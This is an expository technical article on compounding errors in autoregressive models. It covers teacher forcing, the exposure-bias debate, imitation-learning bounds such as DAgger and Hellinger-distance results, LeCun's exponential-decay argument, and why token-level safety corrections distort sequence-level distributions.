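# Compounding errors in autoregressive generation: exposure bias, token-level correction and trajectory-level training

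## How sequence models learn and how they generate

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one piece at a time, basing each new piece on the ones before it. Large language models write text this way, and so do some image, audio and video generators. Developers usually train such a model on sequences that people wrote or recorded, so in training every prediction starts from correct material. In use, the model has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. An early mistake can then make later ones more likely or more serious, and error that grows with length in this way is usually called compounding error. Researchers have argued since 2015 about how much this matters in practice, and whether it is worth training a model on its own output, or on whole outputs instead of single steps.

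### One token at a time

The pieces are called tokens: words, parts of words or, in an image model, codes that stand for small patches of the picture. Take the sentence "She poured the tea" and pretend that each word is one token. Its probability is a product of four factors: the probability that a sentence opens with "She", times the probability of "poured" after "She", times that of "the" after "She poured", times that of "tea" after "She poured the". In general, for a sequence of $T$ tokens,

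$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any distribution over sequences. The tokens to the right of the bar are the prefix. If the four factors were 0.05, 0.002, 0.4 and 0.1, the sentence would have a probability of four in a million. The network computes the factors by taking a prefix as input and outputting a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

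A model generates text by repeating the same next-token prediction in a loop. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) describes the simplest form of this loop. The prefix starts as a special opening symbol. Each step draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the prefix. The loop normally ends when the model produces a special end token, and the finished sequence is called a rollout, or trajectory. With the numbers above, sampling picks "tea" one time in ten and "concrete" perhaps one time in a hundred. If it picks "concrete", the model has to continue "She poured the concrete", because the loop never revises earlier tokens.

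One can also generate text by taking the most probable token at every step. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) points out that this does not always produce the most probable sentence, because a slightly less probable token now may lead to a much more probable continuation. Beam search reduces this kind of error by keeping several candidate sentences at each step. Such search errors are different from compounding errors, because a search can miss the most probable sentence even when every probability in the model is correct.

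### Training on correct prefixes

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard method, adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the sum of the log-probabilities of the real tokens in the training data, each given the real tokens before it. In "She poured the tea", for example, the fourth term is the log-probability of "tea" given "She poured the". Even if the model puts most of its probability on "coffee", the training step computes the loss for "tea" and makes the next prediction from "She poured the tea".

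This is called teacher forcing, and it goes back to Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). In a passage that Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* reproduces, they describe replacing a unit's actual output with "the teacher signal" in all the network's later computations, and they note that people already used this technique frequently.

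Teacher forcing is efficient because every prefix is known in advance, so no prediction depends on the model's earlier ones. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can process a 1,000-token document in one pass and return 1,000 predictions, each with its own loss, as long as a mask keeps each position from using later tokens. The recurrent networks of 2015 had to process tokens one at a time because they carried a running summary from each token to the next, but they did not have to generate any text under teacher forcing. Training on the model's own output loses this advantage because the model must generate 999 tokens one after another before its thousandth prediction can be scored.

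A second and perhaps more awkward problem with training on model-written prefixes is finding the correct next token. A prefix from the data comes with its next token, but the data may contain no continuation for a model-written prefix such as "She poured the concrete". The right continuation must then come from another source, and Ranzato and colleagues note that computing the best next word for an arbitrary model-written prefix is generally intractable in text generation. Scheduled sampling, an early remedy that mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes, avoids this problem by keeping the original text as the target.

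People disagree about how to describe the standard loss. Ranzato and colleagues call it word-level and say that it trains a model to predict the next word without considering the whole sequence. *SEARNN*, a workshop paper on training recurrent networks, calls it sequence-level because the individual terms add up to the log-probability of the entire sequence. Both are partly right, since the sum does describe whole sequences, but only those in the data. If a sentence such as "She poured the concrete into her cup" is not in the data, the loss discourages it only indirectly, because any probability the model gives it is unavailable for real sentences.

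Schmidt concludes that training on true prefixes follows directly from combining the chain rule with maximum likelihood, so anyone who cares only about likelihood has no reason to use generated prefixes. Objecting to teacher forcing therefore amounts to wanting something other than likelihood, a point its critics tend to skip.

### Generation as imitation

Imitation learning is the study of how a machine can learn a task from an expert's recorded behaviour. The learner is in some state, takes an action, and lands in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies these terms to language generation. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, the policy is the language model, and the expert is whatever process wrote the corpus. Appending the token to the prefix gives the new state.

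Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning: predict the expert's action in the situations that the expert met. With a suitable loss, as Arora and colleagues show, it is the same thing as teacher forcing. Write $\ell(s)$ for how far the model's next-token distribution departs from the expert's at prefix $s$. Then the quantity that training reduces and the quantity that matters in use are

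$$L_{\text{train}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\text{expert}}}\,\ell(s),\qquad L_{\text{use}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\text{model}}}\,\ell(s).$$

Here $d^{\,t}_{\text{expert}}$ is the distribution of prefixes in the expert's text at step $t$, and $d^{\,t}_{\text{model}}$ is the distribution of prefixes in the model's rollouts at the same step. The two formulas differ only in that subscript.

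A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in training and those it receives in use. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, classify this case more narrowly as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. For example, a sensible continuation of "She poured the concrete" is the same in training and in use, but the prefix is rarer in one than in the other.

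In plain text generation, appending a token is deterministic, so once the prompt is fixed, only the model's own choices can make its prefixes diverge from the expert's. In robotics or driving, the environment also affects the next state.

The number of steps $T$ is the horizon. An error at one step can affect every later step, and in the worst case the total loss can grow with the square of $T$. Ranzato and colleagues had sentences of roughly 10 to 30 words in mind. A language model today may write many thousands of tokens in one response, so a conclusion that held for captions and translated sentences in 2015 might not hold at that length.

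### Two ways to measure a mismatch

Much of the later argument turns on how to measure the distance between the model's distribution and the target. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. With $p$ for the target and $q$ for the model,

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

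Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over what the target produces, and reverse KL over what the model produces. Two possible next tokens are enough to show how much that changes (with natural logarithms):

| Case | Target | Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model nearly drops a common token | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
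| The model often produces a rare token | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

If the tokens in the upper row are "tea" and "coffee", half of the target's samples are "coffee", but the model gives it a probability of only 0.01. The forward average weights this mismatch heavily, so forward KL is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.01)\approx 1.61$. The reverse average gives it almost no weight because the model almost never produces "coffee". If the model dropped "coffee" altogether, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL only about 0.69. The lower row is the opposite case. If its second token is "concrete", the model produces it half the time while the target almost never does, so reverse KL is larger than forward KL.

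Teacher forcing minimises forward KL. The per-step loss that Arora and colleagues use is the forward KL at a single prefix, which differs from the ordinary training loss only by a constant that does not depend on the model. By the chain rule, forward KL over whole sequences is the sum of next-token forward KLs at prefixes that the *target* produces, while reverse KL is the sum of next-token reverse KLs at prefixes that the *model* produces. A method that aims to minimise reverse KL therefore ordinarily has to generate rollouts to obtain those prefixes.

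### Two claims under one name

The concern entered the literature on neural text generation in 2015. In June, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues described a "discrepancy between training and inference" in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They warned that early mistakes could quickly grow, because they might take the model into a region it had never met in training. In November, Ranzato and colleagues named the discrepancy exposure bias, since the model is "only exposed to the training data distribution, instead of its own predictions". Both groups credited SEARN, a 2009 method for training a predictor on the consequences of its own decisions, as earlier work on the problem. Bengio and colleagues added that people working on control and reinforcement learning had already noticed the mismatch. The problem also arises outside text. *Professor Forcing*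 (2016) proposed another early remedy and applied it to language, raw audio, handwriting and images.

From the start, the term "exposure bias" has covered two claims. The first is that a model trained with teacher forcing gets its prefixes from a different source during generation than during training. This is true by construction for every such model. The second is that this mismatch does serious damage, as errors accumulate and the text becomes repetitive, incoherent or false. This claim is empirical, and whether it is true can vary between models.

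The size of the mismatch depends on how closely the model fits the data. A model that matched the data distribution exactly would generate each prefix as often as it occurs in the data, so there would be no shift, even with teacher forcing. Schmidt similarly argues that teacher forcing can reproduce the training distribution if the model has enough capacity.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{80}$ possible twenty-word sequences, so nearly every long prefix is new to the model, including the flawless ones in a held-out book. A language model that could not predict well after unseen prefixes would be useless, so novelty alone does not make a generated prefix a problem. The remaining question is whether the model predicts worse after the unseen prefixes that its own mistakes create. A mistake need not always have this effect, since "She poured the concrete" can be continued sensibly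 with "into the mould".

In 2019, Schmidt doubted that anyone had shown exposure bias to cause serious damage. On his reading of the literature, nobody had separated its effects from ordinary differences in how well models predict held-out text, and researchers who looked for explicit effects had found nothing significant. He also thought translation was a poor task for detecting exposure bias, because the source sentence constrains the output regardless of what the model has just written. Arora and colleagues, who argue that errors do accumulate, still called the matter an "active debate" in 2022.

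Shen and colleagues still make the strong claim about exposure bias, and state it about as strongly as anyone. They argue that because teacher forcing resets the input to the true token after every mistake, the model never learns to recover, and once it has drifted beyond its training data its output "inevitably degenerates into hallucination". Theirs is a position paper, and its evidence for this claim is argument and other people's results, which is weak support for the word "inevitably".

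Proofs can establish how fast errors could compound under stated assumptions, and which assumptions make that growth disappear, but a worst-case bound doesn't show whether any trained model comes near it. Measurements on trained models test this directly. They are hard to interpret, though, because someone has to decide what a good continuation of a flawed prefix would have been, and long tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to compounding errors.

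Training experiments test whether changing the prefixes or the objective improves the output. If it does, a smaller mismatch is one possible reason, but Schmidt suspected that many of the early remedies worked as plain regularisation, meaning that they helped the model generalise as any well-chosen noise might. Safety experiments test whether a model that behaves well at each ordinary step can still produce a harmful whole. In some of them an attacker chooses the prefix, so a failure shows that the model cannot recover from that prefix, but not that it would ever have generated the prefix itself.

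## Theory: how fast errors can compound

The standard worst case for behaviour cloning comes from robotics research. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the learner's loss can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon. Most of the later theory is about one quantity in their short derivation.

### The quadratic bound

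Suppose an expert always takes the same action in a given state, and a learner imitates the expert for $T$ steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states the *expert* reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. Behaviour cloning trains the learner to reduce $\varepsilon$, which one can estimate as the error rate on held-out expert data.

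Now let the learner act on its own. Until its first mistake it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert would have reached, and the training error rate still applies. The first mistake therefore comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that there is no guarantee of any kind. The learner may be somewhere that the training data never covered, and in the worst case it pays 1 at every step from $t$ to $T$, which is $T-t+1$ in total. With $\pi$ for the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert's,

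$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can spoil. For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a hundred unrelated predictions would contain 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound on the extra cost is 10. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle expression is about half the bound.

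Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which the expected number of wrong outputs is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 .$$

A simple task gives exactly this formula. Each output should repeat the previous bit, but the learner flips it by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. After one flip, every later output is wrong until a second flip corrects the error. With the numbers above, about 4.7 of the 100 outputs are wrong on average, although the learner errs only once in a thousand steps when the previous bit is correct.

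The quadratic growth can't continue forever. In the bit-copying task, the share of wrong outputs levels off at one half. In general, the total cost can't exceed $T$, so once $T$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, the bound is consistent with every step being wrong. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, that happens at 1,000 steps, a fairly short response for a current language model.

### DAgger and the cost of one mistake

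An obvious remedy is to train the learner in the states that it actually reaches. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed a method called forward training, which trains a separate policy for each step, in order, on the states to which the earlier policies lead. This removes the mismatch but requires $T$ policies, which is hopeless for long tasks. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 to get a similar effect with a single policy:

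1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

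The dataset gradually fills with states that the learner's own mistakes produce, each paired with the expert's action in that state. In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, because a barely trained policy tends to reach states that a better one would never visit.

The analysis of DAgger needs one new quantity. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $J_t$ be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest, so that $J_0$ is the expert's cost and $J_T$ the learner's. Then

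$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(J_t-J_{t-1}\right)\;\le\;u\,T\,\varepsilon' .$$

The inequality holds because $J_t$ and $J_{t-1}$ differ only in who acts at step $t$. If the learner and the expert would take the same action there, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most $u$. The learner chose all the actions before step $t$, so the error rate $\varepsilon'$ is the rate at which the two disagree in states the *learner* reaches.

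The quantity $u$ measures what researchers call recoverability. If an expert driver can steer back into the lane within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, $u$ is about as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Text has both kinds of mistake. A slip like "concrete" for "tea" is easy to recover from, but a false line early in a proof can make everything after it worthless if the format allows no corrections.

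For $T=100$, an error rate of 0.001 and $u=2$, the DAgger bound is 0.2, against 10 for behaviour cloning. This comparison overstates DAgger's advantage, because the error rate is measured in the expert's states for behaviour cloning and in the policy's own states for DAgger. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 in the expert's states may err much more often in its own, and its DAgger bound would then exceed 0.2.

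Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, the loop has produced at least one policy whose extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. Their proof treats the rounds as a game of online learning, in which the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. It assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition that deep networks don't generally meet. If no available policy imitates the expert well in all those states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large even with more rounds.

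Step 3 takes the most work, because a person would have to say how to continue thousands of flawed drafts, many of which a competent writer would not have started. On-policy distillation, a descendant of DAgger, avoids this labor by using another model as the expert.

### The argument from $(1-e)^n$

A much simpler calculation has probably had more influence on the public debate. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture that he gave at Harvard while he worked at New York University and Meta, called autoregressive language models "doomed". Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

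$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n .$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, only about 37% of 100-token answers are correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes this decay as a half-life. The chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and about every 700 at 0.1%. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would fix this.

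This argument has little to do with the prefixes used in training, although people often cite it together with exposure bias. The error rate $e$ is the same at every step, so the model gets no worse after a mistake, and the result would be the same for a model trained entirely on its own output. The pessimistic conclusion comes entirely from counting the whole answer as wrong if it contains a single bad token.

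According to Miranda, the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. LeCun has acknowledged at least the independence assumption, though the Harvard slide leaves it out. His slides from an earlier seminar at New York University state it explicitly, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

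Independence is actually not the most important of the three. For any model whatsoever,

$$P(\text{correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the probability of leaving the set of correct answers at step $t$, given that the output has not left it already. This is just the chain rule again. If $e_t$ stays above some fixed level however long the answer gets, the probability of a correct answer decays exponentially, whether or not the errors are independent. If $e_t$ shrinks like $c/t$, the decay is only a power law, $n^{-c}$, and if $e_t$ shrinks fast enough the probability levels off above zero. So the question is how the error rate changes along the answer, which nobody can settle by algebra.

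Recovery depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. LeCun's slide shows correct answers as a small tree inside the tree of all possible token sequences, and an output that leaves the small tree can never get back in. If the small tree contains only flawless answers, no output can recover from a mistake. But one could also count an answer as correct if it contains a mistake, a remark that the last line was wrong, and then the right result. Many outputs with mistakes would then stay in the small tree, and $e$ could be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes.

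Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a two-state model in which the output is either on track or off track. At each step, an on-track output goes off track with probability $e$, and an off-track output gets back with probability $r$. Over time, the share of outputs on track approaches $r/(e+r)$. With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.1$ this limit is 91%, while $(1-e)^n$ gives 37% at 100 tokens and almost zero at 1,000. Miranda is mainly thinking of systems with a separate checker, such as the one for the formal proof language Lean, which can reject a bad step so that the system backs up and tries again. He proposes fitting both curves to success rates at different lengths. His post reports no results, so the idea is worth testing but does not refute the formula.

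Another reply is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the $n$ tokens into $k$ key ones, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and $n-k$ others whose error rate approaches zero as context accumulates:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key in this sense. A 1,000-token answer would then have 90 key tokens. If each had a 1% error rate and the other tokens had none, the answer would be correct 40% of the time, against 0.004% under the original formula. With a constant 9% share, accuracy still decays exponentially with length, but at a slower rate. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens $k$ has to grow more slowly than the answer length $n$, a hypothesis they do not test. They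 describe their work as a synthesis, without fitted curves.

### When the model class contains the expert

The $T^2\varepsilon$ derivation takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead start from the training data and ask how good the imitation of whole sequences must become. They measure this with the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2,$$

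where $x$ runs over complete sequences. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common.

Suppose that the learner picks a model from a class $\Pi$ of $|\Pi|$ candidates, that one of these candidates is the expert itself, and that the learner minimises the ordinary log loss on $m$ expert sequences. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\text{learner},\text{expert})\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

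This formula does not contain the sequence length $T$. With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and $\delta=0.01$, the distance is at most 0.0037 for sequences of ten tokens or ten thousand. The result follows from a standard guarantee for maximum likelihood, because the per-token log losses add up to the negative log-probability of the whole sequence. Real networks have infinitely many possible weight settings, but versions of the result cover infinite classes by replacing $\ln|\Pi|$ with another measure of class size.

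Foster and colleagues then show that if the expert is deterministic and the total reward for a sequence is between 0 and $R$, the learner's expected reward is at most $4R\,D_H^2$ below the expert's. In the same example, this bound is about 1.5% of the maximum reward.

This is consistent with the tight quadratic bound because the argument counts sequences that contain a disagreement between learner and expert, instead of counting wrong steps. The probability of at least one disagreement is the same whether we run the expert and check the learner's choices at each step, or run the learner and check the expert's, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. So a learner that rarely disagrees anywhere in an expert sequence also rarely goes wrong in its own, and each sequence with a disagreement loses at most $R$.

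For example, if 1% of sequences contain a mistake, $T=100$ and each step costs at most 1, the expected extra cost is at most 1. If each of those sequences contains one wrong step, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is also 1, so the old bound is accurate. If the learner is wrong at every step of those sequences, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, so the old bound is 100 times too high. The old analysis combined the highest per-step error that the data allow with the most damaging way of scattering the errors. These can't occur together when the class contains the expert and training finds a good match to it.

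For deterministic experts, the dependence on $T$ also varies with whether the steps share parameters and whether the total reward has a fixed limit. A transformer shares parameters across steps because it applies the same weights at every position. If each step has separate parameters, the class gets larger as $T$ grows and a factor of $T$ returns. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ is $T$.

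| Growth of the bound with length | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on total reward | None | $T$ |
| Up to 1 per step | $T$ | $T^2$ |

A fixed limit is natural when someone judges an answer as a whole, for instance by checking whether a program runs.

Human writers are not deterministic, since they can continue the same opening in many good ways. The bound on the distance between whole-sequence distributions still holds for a random expert, but it gives a weaker guarantee on reward. The shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ instead of $1/m$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. With a fixed limit on total reward, length still doesn't matter. But if every step can earn up to 1, learning anything useful can take a number of sequences proportional to $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case interactive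 training can't avoid this either, though a condition similar to recoverability reduces the requirement to order $T$.

Foster and colleagues also find that with shared parameters, interactive methods like DAgger have no general advantage over behaviour cloning in how error grows with length, though they can have other advantages. In one two-step construction, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the right second action is easy to learn. Behaviour cloning has to copy the pattern, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and they expect interaction to help in practice for reasons the theory does not yet capture.

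Their experiments vary the horizon while keeping the number of expert sequences fixed. The tasks include Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Each imitator had the same neural network architecture as its expert but started from random weights. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more. As the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert hardly changed. In BeamRider, the shortfall shrank slightly with length, perhaps because longer sequences contain more examples to learn from.

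In the language experiment, by contrast, the shortfall increased with the horizon. A small transformer had to complete strings made of three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order, and it earned a reward of 1 only if the whole string was valid. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings are harder to complete and need a more complex expert, so the relevant model class has to grow too. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights rises with string length. A driving task showed a milder version of the same pattern.

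This explanation is reasonable and consistent with the theorem, but it makes the theorem less reassuring for text. Long documents also tend to require more than short ones, such as remembering a character's name or a definition from many pages earlier. Every imitator also had the same architecture as its expert, so all of these experiments satisfied by design the assumption that the class contains the expert.

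### When no model in the class is exactly right

A language model has a finite number of parameters, and it would be surprising if any setting of them reproduced the distribution of human text exactly. A small student that imitates a large teacher is in the same position almost by design. Under such misspecification the best one can hope for is a model about as good as the best in the class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, a group that also includes Foster, ask how close training can get to that. They look for a guarantee of the form

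$$D_H^2(\text{learner},\text{target})\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\text{target})\;+\;(\text{a term that vanishes with more data}).$$

For ordinary log-loss training, $C$ can be of order $T$. The best available model may then be close to the target while training selects one much further away, and the gap grows with sequence length even with unlimited data.

An example with two candidate models shows how this can happen. Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens, and one document in 1,000 is in an unusual format. Model A is perfect on ordinary documents, but in the unusual ones it gives each token a tenth of the right probability. Its average excess loss is $0.001\times1000\times\ln 10\approx2.3$ per document. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.002 per token, or 2.0 per document. Log-loss training therefore selects B. But A's distribution over whole documents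 is almost right, with a squared Hellinger distance of about 0.002, while B's small errors add up over 1,000 tokens to a distance of roughly 0.8. Log loss adds up A's error over all 1,000 tokens of an unusual document, whereas the Hellinger distance counts the document as wrong only once.

A model that gives probability zero to a single token in the data, like the one that dropped "coffee" altogether, has an infinite loss, so training will not select it even if it is otherwise the best in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if $W$ limits how far any model underestimates the probability of a token, $C$ is roughly $T\ln W$. The full bound also includes the probability that the guarantee fails. They suggest some practical improvements, such as mixing the target's own probabilities into the loss when they are available, but the factor of $T$ remains.

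Changing the loss doesn't remove it either. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any procedure that sets its next-token rules one position at a time, in order. Each choice may depend on the target's exact rules up to that point and on the procedure's own earlier choices, but not on information about later positions. If every position has its own parameters, minimising any sum of per-token losses is such a procedure, and so are some online imitation methods, including forward training. They construct a problem in which every such procedure ends up, on average, at a distance from the target of order $T$ times the best possible distance. Roughly, an early rule determines which prefixes occur later, but the procedure has to fix that rule without information about which prefixes will allow the later rules to match the target.

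This theorem is narrower than the phrase "next-token prediction barrier" suggests. It concerns classes without shared parameters, whereas transformers share theirs. The best model in the construction is also only $2^{-T}$ away from the target. For $T=20$ that is about one in a million, so an error twenty times larger would still be tiny. The theorem therefore establishes that the *ratio* can be large, but not whether this also happens when the best model has a noticeable error. Rohatgi and colleagues also leave open whether interactive methods that don't proceed position by position could do better.

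The $\rho$-estimator avoids this problem in principle, with a constant $C$ that does not depend on length. It compares each candidate with every rival by taking the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole sequence and passing it through a function bounded between −1 and 1. This limits how much any one sequence can count against a candidate. In the example above, model A would lose at most one point for each unusual document instead of 2,300 units of log loss. However, the method has to find the candidate whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider computationally impractical for large classes.

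There is also unlikely to be a fast substitute that works equally well in every case. For a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce $C$ to far below a power of $T$, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as people believe. At least with an alphabet of two tokens, an algorithm can still reduce $C$ moderately, to order $T/K$, by learning blocks of $K$ tokens as single units, but the computation required grows very quickly with $K$.

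The optimistic results therefore differ from the pessimistic ones mainly in assuming that the model class contains the target. When it does, more data reduce the share of spoiled sequences regardless of their length; otherwise, some error remains after any amount of data and can grow with $T$. Foster and colleagues show that log-loss training on a misspecified class still keeps its independence from length if the best model is close to the expert in $\chi^2$-divergence. Model A does badly on this stricter measure, which heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything the expert does.

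These results don't predict how a particular trained model will behave. Applying the misspecification results requires the distance between the best model in the class and the true distribution of text, which nobody knows. Even a large distance may not matter in practice, because the Hellinger distance covers every possible way of scoring the output. Model B's documents may differ from human ones only in how often they use certain words, a statistically detectable difference that a reader would never notice. The older bounds have the same limitation. Two models with a held-out error rate of 0.001 satisfy the same $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, but one may correct its errors within a sentence while the other repeats them to the end of the page.

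## Theory: why correcting each token does not correct the sequence

The bounds so far describe a model that imitates a fixed target. Often, though, developers have a model that already writes well and want to stop it from producing a certain kind of output. Correcting the next-token probabilities, for instance by banning every token that would make the output unsafe, can leave the distribution over whole outputs wrong even if each correction works as intended. This is because the right probability for a token depends on what the model will write after it.

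### The missing factor

Suppose a check can label any finished output safe or unsafe. The simplest way to get only safe outputs is rejection sampling: generate complete outputs and discard the unsafe ones. The remaining outputs follow the conditioned model, which gives unsafe outputs zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the safe ones unchanged.

The conditioned model has a next-token rule of its own. Let $p$ be the original model, and let $c(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ be the probability that an output beginning with these tokens ends up safe when $p$ writes the rest. Bayes' rule then gives

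$$p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\text{safe})=\frac{p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\;c(w_1,\dots,w_t)}{c(w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})}.$$

The rule multiplies each token's probability by $c$, the chance that the output ends safe after that token, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When these corrected probabilities are multiplied over a whole output, every $c$ cancels except the first and the last. The first is the overall probability of a safe output, and the last is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. The result is exactly the distribution that rejection sampling produces.

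A token-level correction leaves out $c$. Suppose, for example, that each output has two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. These might be two ways to begin an answer to a risky question, neither harmful in itself. The second token makes the output unsafe with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so half of all outputs are unsafe. The exact rule gives A a weight of $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ and B a weight of $0.5\times0.9=0.45$, which become 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. At the second token, $c$ is either 0 or 1, so the exact rule just bans unsafe tokens.

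| Correction | Probability of A | Share of unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Halve the risk at the second token | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reweight only the first token | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Ban unsafe second tokens | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact rule at both tokens | 0.1 | 0 |

The ban makes every output safe, but A is still five times as likely as in the conditioned model. Half of the outputs begin with A and then continue in a way that the original model would produce only one time in ten. In real text such continuations may well be awkward, because the ban stops the model from finishing the answer in its usual way.

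The error at the first token does more harm when the later correction is imperfect. Halving the risk at the second token leaves 25% of outputs unsafe, and 90% of those begin with A. If the probability of A were also lowered to 0.1, only 9% of outputs would be unsafe.

The distortion can become much larger in longer outputs, even though no prediction is worse than the one before it. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the original model gives to the permitted tokens at step $t$. The ban divides by $Z_t$ at every step, so a safe output $w$ ends up with probability $p(w)/\prod_t Z_t$, whereas the conditioned model gives it $p(w)/P(\text{safe})$. The more probability the ban removes along an output, the more it inflates that output's probability. If it removes a tenth of the probability at each of 20 steps along one output and nothing along another, the first becomes about 8 times too likely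 relative to the second. Over 100 such steps, the factor is about 38,000.

### Constrained decoding

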